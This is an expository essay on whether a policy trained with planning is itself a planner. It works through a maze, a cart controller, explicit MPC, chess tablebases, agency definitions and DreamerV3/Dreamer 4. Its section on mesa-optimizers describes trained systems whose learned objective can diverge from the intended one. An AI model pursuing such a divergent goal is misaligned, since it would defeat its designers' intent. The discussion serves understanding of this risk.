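# Whether Planning Done in Training Makes a Trained Policy a Planner

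## Planning done in training, planning done in use, and what a mesa-optimizer is

In artificial intelligence, planning means using a model of the world to work out what to do before doing it. Some systems plan each time they act. Others benefit from planning only during training, when a learning algorithm adjusts the system, and respond to each situation directly once in use. It is unsettled whether a system of the second kind is itself a planner. The question matters to AI safety because a well-known argument in that field concerns trained systems that run their own searches, for goals that may differ from those their designers intended.

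A small maze shows why it can be hard to say whether an agent plans. Two agents start at the same entrance and take the shortest path to the exit. The first carries a map, and at every junction it counts the steps in each remaining route and takes the shortest. The second carries a table that lists which way to go at each junction. Its programmer had a computer fill in the table beforehand by running the same comparison on the same map for every junction, and then deleted the map. An observer would see both agents make the same turns in the same order.

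The agent with the map is the more obvious planner. If someone bricks up a corridor and marks the change on the map, the map agent takes another route, while the table agent walks into the new wall. But the table agent's original route was good because planning produced every entry in its table, and the entries would have been different if the exit had been somewhere else. On one view, this is enough to make the agent and the process that produced it goal-directed when taken together.

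### Planning on the spot and planning ahead of need

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that determines what a system does given what it observes. The table in the maze is a very simple policy. A world model is a component that predicts the results of an action, as the map does in the maze. Planning uses a world model to compare courses of action and improve the choice among them.

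Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put this more formally. They write any kind of planning as a function f: (M, Π) → Π, where M is the set of possible models and Π the set of possible policies. The function takes a model and a policy and returns a policy that is better according to that model, though the new policy may be worse in the world if the model is wrong. The formula doesn't specify when the planning happens or how many situations the improved policy covers.

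In decision-time planning, an agent that meets a situation runs its model forward from there, estimates how good the various outcomes would be, chooses a single action, and usually discards the estimates. The map agent works like this, and so do conventional chess programs, which may spend minutes on a move. Background planning improves stored values or a stored policy for many situations, well before the agent meets most of them, so that choosing an action later takes only a quick query. Decision-time planning adapts at once to a changed goal and can use extra computing power, but, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) puts it, it "inherits the model's errors afresh at every step". Background planning suits tasks that demand fast responses, but its results become outdated when the world changes.

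The classic example of background planning is Dyna, designed by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. A Dyna agent learns a model from its real experience. Between real steps, it uses the model to generate imagined steps and updates its stored values from them, with the same rule it uses for real steps. This can greatly reduce the number of attempts the agent needs to learn a task. In one maze of 47 squares, an agent without imagined steps took about 25 attempts to reach near-optimal behavior, while an agent with 50 imagined steps per real step took about three.

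Background planning can continue during use, however. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described Dyna as combining trial-and-error learning with "execution-time planning", because a Dyna agent goes on planning while it acts. If its usual corridor is closed, the agent will blunder about for a while, until its model is updated and background planning finds a new route. A Dyna agent turns into the table agent only when someone stops the updates.

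The table agent was produced by training-time planning, which is planning whose results reach the finished policy only through changes to its parameters, the adjustable numbers (here, the table entries) that training sets. Training-time planning includes more than background planning. A program that learns chess by playing against itself may run a full search before every move of every training game. Each search is decision-time planning, since it helps choose a move for the position on the board. But training also adjusts the program's neural network toward the moves that the search rated best. If the developers later use the network without the search, the search results affect its play only through the parameters, so the searches also count as training-time planning.

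Researchers call an optimization amortized when its computation is done in training and each later answer needs only one evaluation, which takes little compute. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) uses the word for policies that learn from simulated experience, where the optimization is "amortized into the policy parameters" and leaves no planning problem to solve at run time, when the trained system is in use and its parameters no longer change. Such a policy is reactive, meaning that it outputs an action without comparing the predicted results of alternatives.

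### What makes a system an optimizer

Discussion in AI safety has focused more on the word "optimizer" than on "planner". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high under an objective function explicitly represented within the system.

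The definition requires the system to run the search itself. A search that somebody else ran on its behalf does not count, which is enough to exclude the table agent. The search can be over almost any kind of option, including outputs, policies, plans and strategies, and it need not involve a world model. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, is an optimizer on this definition because it searches for parameter settings that reduce error, although it predicts nothing about the consequences of actions. Planning algorithms are also optimizers because they search through possible plans. The system must also contain the objective that the search uses to score options, which for the map agent is the number of steps to the exit. It is not enough that an observer could describe the system as though it had an objective.

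A bottle cap is the standard example of something that was optimized but is not an optimizer. It reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible tools for one that would do the job. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of ordinary image classifiers, which training optimizes for low error but which generally do no optimizing themselves.

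When training produces an optimizer, two optimizers are involved. The base optimizer is the training process that selects the policy, typically gradient descent, and the base objective is the criterion it uses to select. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that is itself an optimizer; "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", one level below instead of above. The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. The mesa-objective is the objective that the mesa-optimizer's own search uses. Training finds this objective because it gives good results on the training tasks, and no programmer specifies it. It can therefore differ from the base objective on other tasks. Suppose that training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent whose internal objective is to reach red things will do well in training but will not pursue a blue door.

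The term "behavioral objective" also applies to systems that have no such internal objective. A system's behavioral objective is the one it appears to pursue, or, more exactly, the one that a perfect method of inferring objectives from behavior would recover. Everything has a behavioral objective in a trivial sense, since even a bottle cap perfectly meets the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The table agent's behavioral objective, to reach the exit in the fewest steps, is more informative, but the agent has no mesa-objective. Hubinger gave a larger example in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, had a clear behavioral objective, which was to win. He guessed that inside it was mostly a "grab bag of heuristics", without a coherent objective of its own, but said this was only a guess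 because it is hard to know what goes on inside such systems.

All of this follows from defining "optimizer" by internal structure rather than input-output behavior. One objection is that gradient descent mostly selects for behavior, as Daniel Filan pointed out on his podcast AXRP, so a behavioral definition might make it easier to predict what training will produce. Hubinger replied that two systems can behave the same way in training and very differently later. For example, suppose an agent is trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the end of each, then put in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle. An agent that learned to reach the end and one that learned to reach the arrow would behave the same way in the small mazes, but their internal differences would lead them to different places in the larger one.

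This is a good reply for training behavior, but it does less to justify ignoring behavior over all possible inputs. If a table had an entry for every junction under every possible arrangement of walls and exits, and an input reported the arrangement, the table agent would match the map agent everywhere. The definition would still put them in different classes. No such table could exist for a world of realistic size, so in practice internal structure is a fair guide to how a system will handle something new.

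Hubinger and colleagues write that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input independently, "will never be a mesa-optimizer". This applies to the table agent, but not to every policy produced by planning. A neural network is too small to hold a separate entry for every situation it may face, so it has to compute its answers, and the computation might include a search. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long and complicated maze, where a list of every turn takes a lot of space to store but a general procedure for finding paths is fairly short. A training process that favors short programs might therefore produce a procedure that solves any maze, even though the training used only one.

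The definition is vague for cases like this one. Background planning often produces a score for each possible turn at a junction rather than a single direction, and the agent takes the turn with the highest score. Under a literal reading, this could count as a tiny search under a very simple objective. Hubinger and colleagues do not seem to read it that way. They say that a DQN agent, which uses a network to score each available action and then picks the best, would plausibly have to learn something like a search through sequences of moves to play chess well, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. This suggests that picking the best score does not by itself make an agent a mesa-optimizer. They also concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists.

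They do have a way of treating optimization in training and optimization at run time as quantities of the same kind. They measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the set of candidates. Let P be the number of bits that the base optimizer can apply, and N the number of distinct situations, each of which needs its own policy. Let x be the bits that the trained system applies to the situation in front of it, and f(x) the bits that the base optimizer must spend to find a system capable of that. Each situation then receives

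(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Take P = 1,000, and suppose that a system capable of 10 bits of search costs 200 bits to find. With 10 situations, a policy without any search gets 100 bits for each, and the searching system gets 80 + 10 = 90. With 100 situations the policy without search gets 10 and the searching system 18. Varied environments favor search at run time, and narrow ones favor doing the work in advance.

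They present this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. Because it adds the optimization done in training to the optimization done at run time, a bit applied to a given situation in training improves the resulting behavior as much as a bit applied at run time. But only x, the run-time part, bears on whether the system is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues expected that when training uses far more computing power than running the system does, most of the optimization would take place in training and the result would be a network of finely tuned heuristics.

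### Three questions that look like one

The question about the table agent can now be put in three forms, which need not have the same answer.

Whether the frozen policy is a planner depends only on what it computes at run time, once its parameters have stopped changing. The table agent is not a planner, at least if planning requires a model, because the programmer deleted the map. A neural network trained using planning may or may not be a planner, depending on what it learned to compute.

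In the maze case, the policy together with its training is in one sense a planner, because training took a model and a policy and produced a better policy, which is planning by Alver and Precup's formula. It is still disputed whether the table agent can therefore be described as planning its way to the exit as it walks. People do describe each other this way. On AXRP, Filan raised the case of his own behavior when he is on autopilot or carrying out something he decided earlier. Hubinger suggested that a person might run on heuristics and occasionally revise them by careful search. Filan inferred that he is still an optimizer while executing a plan, and Hubinger did not dispute this. But a person carrying out last month's plan still has the machinery that made it, and can use it again when a corridor turns out to be closed. The machinery that produced a frozen policy belonged to the training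 process, which is over.

The frozen policy is a mesa-optimizer if it runs an internal search under an objective of its own. That search could be planning, but a policy that searched over possible outputs without predicting their consequences would also qualify, so a mesa-optimizer need not be a planner. The policy taken together with its training contains the base optimizer, but "mesa-optimizer" refers to an optimizer that the base optimizer produces. Applying the term to the pair would require changing the definition, as some writers have proposed.

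The literature often runs these questions together, mainly because all of them use the word "planning". *World Models* (2026), a survey, at first describes imagination-based planning as simulating candidate action sequences and choosing among them, and lists training a reactive policy on imagined experience separately. Its section on imagination-based planning then covers both methods that plan at decision time and methods that amortize imagination into a policy during training. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* counts Dreamer, an agent whose policy learns inside a learned world model, as a case of background planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* contrasts policy learning of this general kind with planning at inference time. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, defines background planning as planning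 behavior that does not immediately improve the agent's next decision. This definition treats planning as something the agent does even when none of it helps choose the current action. Two researchers could therefore agree on every computation Dreamer performs, in training and afterwards, and still disagree about whether it plans.

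## A controller whose best actions are computed in advance

A cart on a straight track is easier to work through on paper than a maze. Let x be the cart's position in meters relative to a mark on the track, positive to the right and negative to the left. At each step a controller chooses a push u between −1 and 1, and the cart moves to x + u. The penalty for the step is (x + u)² + u², which grows with the cart's distance from the mark after the move and with the size of the push.

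A planner can solve this problem afresh at every step. It has a model, which is that the next state equals x + u, and a solver that looks for the push with the lowest cost. The cost is equal to

2(u + x/2)² + x²/2

and only the first term depends on u. The best push is therefore u = −x/2, which takes the cart half of the way to the mark. If the cart is more than two meters away, that push exceeds the motor's limit. The cost grows as u moves away from −x/2 in either direction, so the best push available is the nearest limit.

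This reasoning covers every possible x, so a programmer can go through it once and store the answer:

- u = 1 if x is below −2
- u = −x/2 if x is between −2 and 2
- u = −1 if x is above 2

The stored rule gives the same push as the planner in every state. From x = 1, both push by −0.5 and bring the cart to 0.5, and then to 0.25. But the stored rule has no model or cost function, and it doesn't compare possible pushes. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires an internal search, so the planner is an optimizer and the stored rule is not. The model and the cost function affect the stored rule only through the numbers in it. If the cost function had weighted pushing twice as heavily, the programmer would have stored −x/3. If the programmer had counted the cost of all future steps instead of only the next one, the cart would cover about 62 percent of the remaining distance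 at each step, as long as the motor stayed within its limits.

### The adaptation test

Suppose a technician reconnects the motor with its wires swapped, so the cart now moves to x − u. If the technician also corrects the planner's model, the solver finds the best push is now x/2. From x = 1 the planner pushes by 0.5 and the cart reaches 0.5, as before. The stored rule still pushes by −0.5, which now takes the cart to 1.5. There it pushes by −0.75, and the cart reaches 2.25. From then on the rule pushes at the limit, and the cart moves one meter farther from the mark at every step. The cost of the first step is 2.5 with the stored rule, 0.5 with the planner, and 1 with a controller that does nothing.

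The planner does well only because the technician corrected its model. If its model still predicted that the cart would move to x + u, the planner would push by −0.5 and send the cart away, just as the stored rule does. The adaptation test checks whether a system can revise its actions. The tester changes how the system's actions affect the world, gives the system information about the change without retraining it, and observes whether its actions change to suit. The planner passes this test, but the stored rule fails because its only input is x, so the technician has no way to give it that information.

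An engineer could give the stored rule an input for the effect of a push, b, so that a push u moves the cart from x to x + bu. The best push is then −bx/(1 + b²), within the motor's limits. A rule that stores this formula and takes both x and b as inputs can handle swapped wires (b = −1) and a motor at half strength (b = 0.5) without comparing any alternatives. Passing the test for one kind of change therefore doesn't show that a system plans, because somebody may have anticipated that change. The same rule would fail if the track began to slope, because it has no input for slopes. A planner with a corrected model could handle the slope too, as long as its model could represent it. Passing the test is better evidence of planning when the system's makers are unlikely to have prepared for the change.

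### Explicit model predictive control

Engineers store rules of this kind for real machines. Many industrial plants use model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a sequence of actions over the next several time steps, carries out only the first, measures the state again and makes a new plan. With a linear model and quadratic costs, each round of planning requires solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem, before the next action is due. This can be difficult for a fast machine with a cheap processor. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad et al., 2002) gave an algorithm that solves the problem beforehand for whole sets of states, and showed that the resulting rule is continuous and made of linear pieces. Engineers call this explicit MPC.

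The finished controller is a table in which each row describes a region of states and gives a simple formula for the action there. The machine finds the region that contains the current state and evaluates its formula. This takes only basic arithmetic, and the engineer can calculate in advance the maximum number of steps needed. According to *A Multiparametric Quadratic Programming Algorithm with Polyhedral Computations* (Bemporad, 2015), the table gives exactly the same actions as solving the quadratic program while the controller runs. Engineers typically tune the ordinary controller in simulation first and then generate the explicit version for deployment, so the same controller often exists as both a planner and a table.

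The constraints determine the regions: within each one, the same limits are binding and a single linear formula gives the best action. The cart has two constraints, the highest push and the lowest. These allow four combinations, but a push cannot be at both limits at once, so the stored rule has three pieces. With q constraints there are at most 2^q regions. Most combinations never occur, but the number of regions still typically grows exponentially with q, and q grows with the number of steps in the plan because each step has its own limits. One of Bemporad's examples, a controller for an electric motor, has 18 constraints, which allow up to 262,144 regions. The controller needed 215, and a laptop computed them in about five seconds.

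Some of these regions result from how the engineer divides up time. Lamakani and Pistikopoulos (2026), in *Towards Fewer Control Laws via Continuous-Time Multiparametric Programming*, compared methods on a simulated distillation column with one input, which has an upper and a lower limit. Planning in ten time steps gave 23 regions, while treating time as continuous gave five. In one of the five, the input never reaches a limit. In two it stays at a limit throughout, and in the other two it starts at a limit and leaves it partway through the plan. Using finer time steps can increase the number of regions in the first method, whereas the five depend only on the possible patterns of switching.

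When the complete table would be too large, engineers can store part of it. Bemporad describes running the ordinary controller in simulation and keeping only the regions it visits most. If the machine later enters a state outside these regions, it can use the formula from the region whose boundaries the state violates least, but it is then not guaranteed to stay within the limits. As with a trained neural network, what such a controller does well depends on which situations came up during its preparation.

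Explicit MPC passes the adaptation test for some changes and fails it for others. Engineers can make the target, measured disturbances and action limits additional inputs to the controller, so an operator can set a new target while the plant is running and the stored controller will respond correctly. These inputs can appear only in the linear term of the cost and the right-hand side of the constraints. The effect of an action on the state appears elsewhere in the problem, so the engineer has to set it before the computation begins. If the actuator reversed, the engineer would have to recompute the whole table.

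### Chess endings solved backward

An endgame tablebase is a larger table of precomputed answers. It covers every chess position with a given small set of pieces and records whether each is a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play. It usually also records the number of moves to a milestone such as checkmate. The mathematician Richard Bellman proposed the idea in 1965.

A computer fills the table by retrograde analysis, working backward from the end of the game. It lists all the positions and marks those in which Black is in checkmate. It then marks the positions from which White can reach one of these in a single move, and after that the positions in which every Black move leads to one White has already been shown to win. It repeats these last two steps, one move further from mate each time, until it finds no more positions to mark. It does the same for Black's wins, and the remaining positions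 are draws. The procedure needs the rules of chess and a definition of winning, and it examines the consequences of every move in every position it covers.

Two kings and a queen can be arranged in fewer than 40,000 distinct ways, counting mirror images and rotations as the same. Each extra piece multiplies the total by about sixty, or more if there are pawns on the board. The totals below cover all combinations of pieces, and the sizes are for Syzygy, a compact tablebase format.

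| Pieces on the board | Positions | Size of the Syzygy tablebase |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 25.8 KB |
| 4 | 125 million | 4.3 MB |
| 5 | 25.9 billion | 979.6 MB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160.2 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | about 2,000 TB (estimated) |

Ronald de Man and Bojun Guo completed the seven-piece tablebase in 2018, and revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, announced it on the chess site Lichess as the first that was free to use. Compressed, it takes up only about a third of a bit per position. A game of chess begins with 32 pieces, and nobody has finished even the eight-piece tablebase. A partial one from 2025, with about 1.3 percent of the positions, occupies 68.8 TB. Lichess estimates that this share includes about half of the eight-piece endings that players actually reach, so here again the choice of what to store depends on what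 is likely to come up.

A chess program that uses a tablebase still does some planning. The table stores a result for each position rather than each move, so the program can try each legal move, look up the position that follows, and play the move with the best result. This is decision-time planning one move deep, with the rules of chess as the model, and the table replaces all planning beyond that move.

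Chess has provided a real test of whether such a controller can adapt. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Some tablebases ignore this rule when giving the distance to checkmate, so they list as wins many positions that would be draws in an actual game. Telling the program about the rule would not correct the stored ratings, so programmers had to compute new tables that account for it.

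### Counting the process that made the rule

The stored rule for the cart would have pushed the other way if the programmer had known about the swapped wires, and the retrograde analysis would have produced a different table if it had used different rules. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses counterfactuals like these to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

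The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares that can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Trying to go right gives the mouse a 70 percent chance of getting the cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and trying to go left gives it a 30 percent chance. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten and the mouse knows this, it will go left instead. It will also go left if the floor becomes so icy that it usually slips, because trying to go left is then the best way to end up on the right.

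Kenton and colleagues turn this into an experimental procedure. The situation has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's policy, and the mechanism of the position is how icy the floor is. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the policy changes in response. Other experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from the means to it. For example, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so its position is only a means.

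The result depends on when the experimenter makes the change. A pre-policy intervention comes before the agent selects its policy, so the agent can take it into account, while a post-policy intervention comes after, when the agent can no longer adapt. Suppose the mouse plays many rounds and learns only from earlier ones. Changing the ice for all the rounds is a pre-policy intervention, and changing it for a single round after the mouse has finished learning is a post-policy intervention. Swapping the cart's wires is a pre-policy intervention if it happens before the programmer works out the rule, and the resulting rule works. If the swap happens afterward, the cart runs away.

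Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat. If someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would go on as before, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so they consider the training process an agent. The learned policy is in general not an agent, because it is frozen after training and won't adapt if the effects of its actions change. They add that the relevant notion of agency often includes the creation process when the aim is to detect goal-directed behavior, and that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

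This suggests a creation-process criterion, under which a system and the process that made it may together count as goal-directed if the process would have made the system differently in a different world. The cart's stored rule and the chess tablebase both meet this criterion, although neither would count as an agent alone.

One problem is that the criterion is easy to meet. A bottle cap together with its manufacturers meets it, because they would have made the cap wider if bottles had wider necks. So does the rock in the pipe together with a plumber who chose it for its size. But manufacturers and plumbers are already agents without the cap or the rock. The verdict is more informative when the process is software, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, because it was not already known whether the software would adapt. Even then, the verdict is about the process. It gives a reason to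 expect the product to bring about certain outcomes in the conditions the process took into account, but it doesn't show what the product will do when those conditions change.

Kenton and colleagues accept that what their method labels a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeler includes. In one of their examples, a training setup has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. When the model includes both, the method identifies two agents, one trying to follow the critic's advice and the other trying to give accurate advice. A coarser model leaves out the critic and has a single agent, which pursues the reward. Similarly, modeling a policy alone and modeling it together with its training can give different verdicts without contradiction.

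### Frozen parameters that still adapt

A frozen policy cannot adapt if its output depends only on its current observation. If it also has a memory, its behavior can change while its parameters stay fixed.

The cart shows how little memory this takes. Suppose the stored rule records its last push and whether the cart moved in that direction. If it did, the rule pushes by −x/2, and if it didn't, by x/2, always within the motor's limits. After the technician swaps the wires, the rule makes one mistake, pushing by −0.5 at x = 1 and sending the cart to 1.5. The record now shows that the cart moved the wrong way, so the next push is 0.75, which brings the cart to 0.75, and the one after that brings it to 0.375. The rule has adapted to the reversal, though nobody has retrained it or changed any of its numbers.

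By the definition in *Discovering Agents*, this rule behaves like an agent with respect to that one change, because its actions adapt to the new effects of pushing. It is not an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it chooses between two stored formulas without searching through possible pushes. A system can therefore adapt without searching at run time.

Neural networks can have much richer memories. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, and a language model bases its output on all the text in its context, which might include a description of what has changed. Kenton and colleagues write that policies "in general" won't be agents, which leaves room for such cases. But their reason, that the policy is frozen, does not distinguish frozen parameters from frozen behavior.

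Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse might become aware of a change by learning over repeated trials, and they treat this as the mouse adapting. If a reinforcement learning policy learned from repeated trials, they would attribute the adaptation to the training process. The difference is that the mouse still has its machinery for learning and the frozen policy does not. Anyone using the adaptation test therefore has to decide which parts belong to the system before saying whether a change in the policy is adaptation or retraining.

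### What a lookup table proves

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before trained policies existed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour. Only finitely many typed conversations fit into an hour, so programmers could in principle list all the sensible ones. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. Block argued that the machine would do as well as an intelligent person in a test of conversation, but that all the intelligence it showed would be its programmers'.

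Block meant this as an objection to defining intelligence purely by behavior, because such a definition cannot distinguish a machine's own intelligence from intelligence that its programmers put into its answers. He acknowledged that nobody could build the machine, because the list would be far too long, but he thought the objection required only that the machine be conceivable. He also accepted that a machine built by people could be intelligent if it worked out its replies, but this one only looks them up in the list.

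On Block's view, the planning behind the cart's stored rule belongs to the programmer, and the rule only passes on the result. Kenton and colleagues would instead count the rule and the programmer together as an agent. Both views agree on what happens when the rule runs and where the planning took place.

The lookup table has since become a standard example in AI safety discussions. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* defines the issue as whether systems that behave like agents must have an agentic internal structure, usually one that includes a search. A table seems to prove that they need not. In a 2019 post on the same forum, Scott Garrabrant conjectured a weaker connection, that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be an agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in whatever process drew attention to it. An enormous table is not necessarily a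 counterexample to this conjecture, because perhaps only an agent-like process could have found the right entries.

Garrabrant's conjecture includes the process that drew attention to the program because a very simple program could print every possible table, including the perfect one, without any planning. Picking out the perfect table would then take the kind of comparison that printing every table leaves out. The conjecture could also fail if a table were perfect by luck. For a maze with 50 junctions and two ways to go at each, a table filled in by coin flips has about one chance in a million billion of matching a given set of correct directions. Garrabrant suggested that a probabilistic version of the conjecture might be more likely to be true.

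Garrabrant emphasized that the conjecture is not precise enough to prove. He wanted definitions of "agent-like behavior" and "agent-like architecture" that would make it both true and useful, but he mostly doubted that any exist. One candidate for the architecture was a world model, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal. He pointed out, though, that it might be hard to define search broadly enough. The cart's programmer, for example, had a model and a goal but found the rule −x/2 by rearranging an equation, without trying out any pushes. If such algebra is not search, the stored rule is a counterexample to the conjecture under that definition. If it is search, many calculations that nobody would call planning may also be search.

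Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that planning happened somewhere, and a policy that behaves well could have involved planning in training but none when it runs. To find out more, we need to know something about what is inside the policy, and the simplest thing to know is its size. Alfred Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* shows how size can rule out a lookup table. Suppose a closed box answers questions, and every answer agrees with some function. The box might contain a program that computes the function or a table of the answers given so far. The program stays the same length however many questions the box answers, but the table needs an entry for each one. If the box has answered more questions than a table of its size could hold, it doesn't contain a table.

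The table can be compact, since frequent entries can have short codes. Suppose it has N entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and entry i appears nᵢ times. In the best possible code, that entry has length log₂(N/nᵢ) bits, so if all the entries are different, the table needs at least N log₂ N bits. Harwood's example is 100 strings of a billion bits, each with an answer at least as long. Written out in full, the table would have at least 200 billion bits, but with a distinct code for each entry the lower bound is only about 1,500, because it leaves out the program that turns the codes back into strings. The bound still grows with the number of questions. For a box containing a program of 10,000 bits, just over 500 different questions with different correct answers are enough to rule out a table.

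Commenters on the post objected that real programs often do something between computing a function and looking it up. A program might divide its input by some number, take the remainder, and look that up in a small table. Harwood replied that such a program does compute part of the function, because it has no separate entry for each input. By this standard, explicit MPC is not a lookup table, although Bemporad uses the term. The motor controller's 215 formulas cover infinitely many states.

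Another commenter asked why the distinction would matter if a table and a program gave the same answers. Harwood answered that the two would differ on some untested inputs if the function had more possible inputs than the table had entries. This is close to Hubinger's reason for defining optimizers by their internal structure. But even if the box doesn't contain a table, it may not contain a planner. The formula −x/2 is very short and is correct for every x within two meters of the mark, yet it involves no search. Neural networks that play chess are far too small to contain a tablebase for the full game, but we can't tell from their size alone whether they look ahead or have learned good formulas.

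## Dreamer, a policy trained inside a learned world model

Dreamer is a reinforcement learning agent that learns a world model from experience and trains its policy on trajectories the model generates. It is a clearer case than a chess network because its designers chose which parts run while it acts. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes its third version, DreamerV3.

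### Training on imagined trajectories

DreamerV3 has three neural networks. The world model predicts the results of actions, the critic estimates the future reward the agent can expect from a given state, and the actor chooses actions. All three train at the same time on recorded experience, which grows as the agent acts.

The world model compresses each observation, such as a frame of a video game, into a code z. It also has a memory h, which it updates at every step from the previous memory, the previous code and the last action. Together, h and z make up the state. From the state, the model reconstructs the observation and predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue. From h alone, it predicts z before the observation arrives. Training reduces the errors in these predictions on recorded sequences. The model can then run without observations by using each predicted code in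 place of a real one.

Hafner and colleagues call this imagination. An imagined trajectory starts from a state in the recorded experience. The actor chooses an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and the two alternate up to a horizon of 16 steps. The agent takes 20 steps per second in the video game Minecraft, so the horizon covers less than a second of play. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to obtain a diamond, so the critic's estimates have to cover nearly everything the agent is working toward.

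Training computes a return Rₜ for each imagined step t, working backward from the end of the trajectory:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁)

Here rₜ is the predicted reward and vₜ is the critic's estimate. The discount γ = 0.997 makes later rewards count slightly less, and λ = 0.95 sets how much the return depends on the rest of the trajectory rather than on the critic. At the last step, the return is the critic's estimate. If the model predicts that the episode will end, nothing after that point counts.

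Suppose the critic estimates a value of 2 at each of the last two steps, and the model predicts a reward of 1 at the earlier one. The return there is 1 + 0.997 × 2, or about 2.99. Training moves the critic's estimate for that state toward 2.99 and makes the action the actor chose there more likely, because the return exceeded the estimate. Over many trajectories, the value of a distant diamond spreads to earlier and earlier states, much as retrograde analysis works backward from checkmate.

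Dreamer's training counts as planning, but it compares courses of action only indirectly. A trajectory contains only one action for each state, and training compares the return from that state with the critic's estimate of how well the actor usually does from there. No step lists the available actions and scores each one.

Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games and simulated robots. It outperformed PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no world model, in all eight. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations or a graded series of easier tasks. An agent must first obtain 11 other items, from logs to an iron pickaxe. The agents in all ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, and each run took nine days on one GPU.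 At the end of training, however, they found a diamond in only about 0.4 percent of episodes. The researchers had also sped up block breaking and provided ready-made crafting actions.

### Tracking the present

When DreamerV3 acts, the world model updates h from the previous state and the last action, then combines h with the new observation to produce z. The actor takes h and z as input and samples an action "without lookahead", as Hafner and colleagues put it. The world model doesn't roll out any futures, and the critic and reward predictor aren't used to choose the action.

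DreamerV3 uses its world model to compare possible courses of action only in training. While acting, it uses the model only to estimate the current state of its environment, like a navigation app that uses its map to work out which road the car is on but not to compare routes. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced this type of world model and likened it to a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction of where something should be with a noisy measurement of where it is.

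The cart with the stored rule −x/2 shows why this kind of tracking is not planning. Suppose its position sensor is unreliable. From x = 1 the cart pushes by −0.5, and a model of its motion predicts it will reach 0.5, but the sensor reads 0.7. The controller takes the average, 0.6, and pushes by −0.3. The controller now uses a world model at every step, but it still computes its push from the stored rule and doesn't evaluate any other push.

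DreamerV3's state probably contains information about the future. Training shapes h to predict what comes next, so h might encode that a monster is approaching. But predicting what will happen is different from comparing what would happen under various actions. The only action the model uses to update its memory is the one the agent has just taken.

Dreamer's agent acts without a built-in search, but the design does not settle what its networks have learned to compute within a single step. The actor might weigh several actions internally, although its three layers leave little room for a long search.

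### What imagination adds to a policy

The successor, Dreamer 4, can be used to measure what training-time planning contributes. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained its world model on 2,541 hours of Minecraft played by human contractors. They then trained a policy to imitate the players and improved it on imagined trajectories. During this last stage, they froze the large network that processes the observations and changed only the small parts that choose actions and estimate values. The agent had no contact with the real game until it was tested on 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each.

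| Item | Success after imitation | Success after imagination | Minutes needed, after imitation | Minutes needed, after imagination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% | 17.2 | 12.4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% | 17.0 | 13.3 |
| Diamond | 0% | 0.7% | – | 20.7 |

The times are averages over successful episodes. The two policies have the same architecture and receive the same inputs, and neither rolls out futures before acting. An engineer who looked only at how they produce actions would call both reactive, although the second is more successful because of planning during training.

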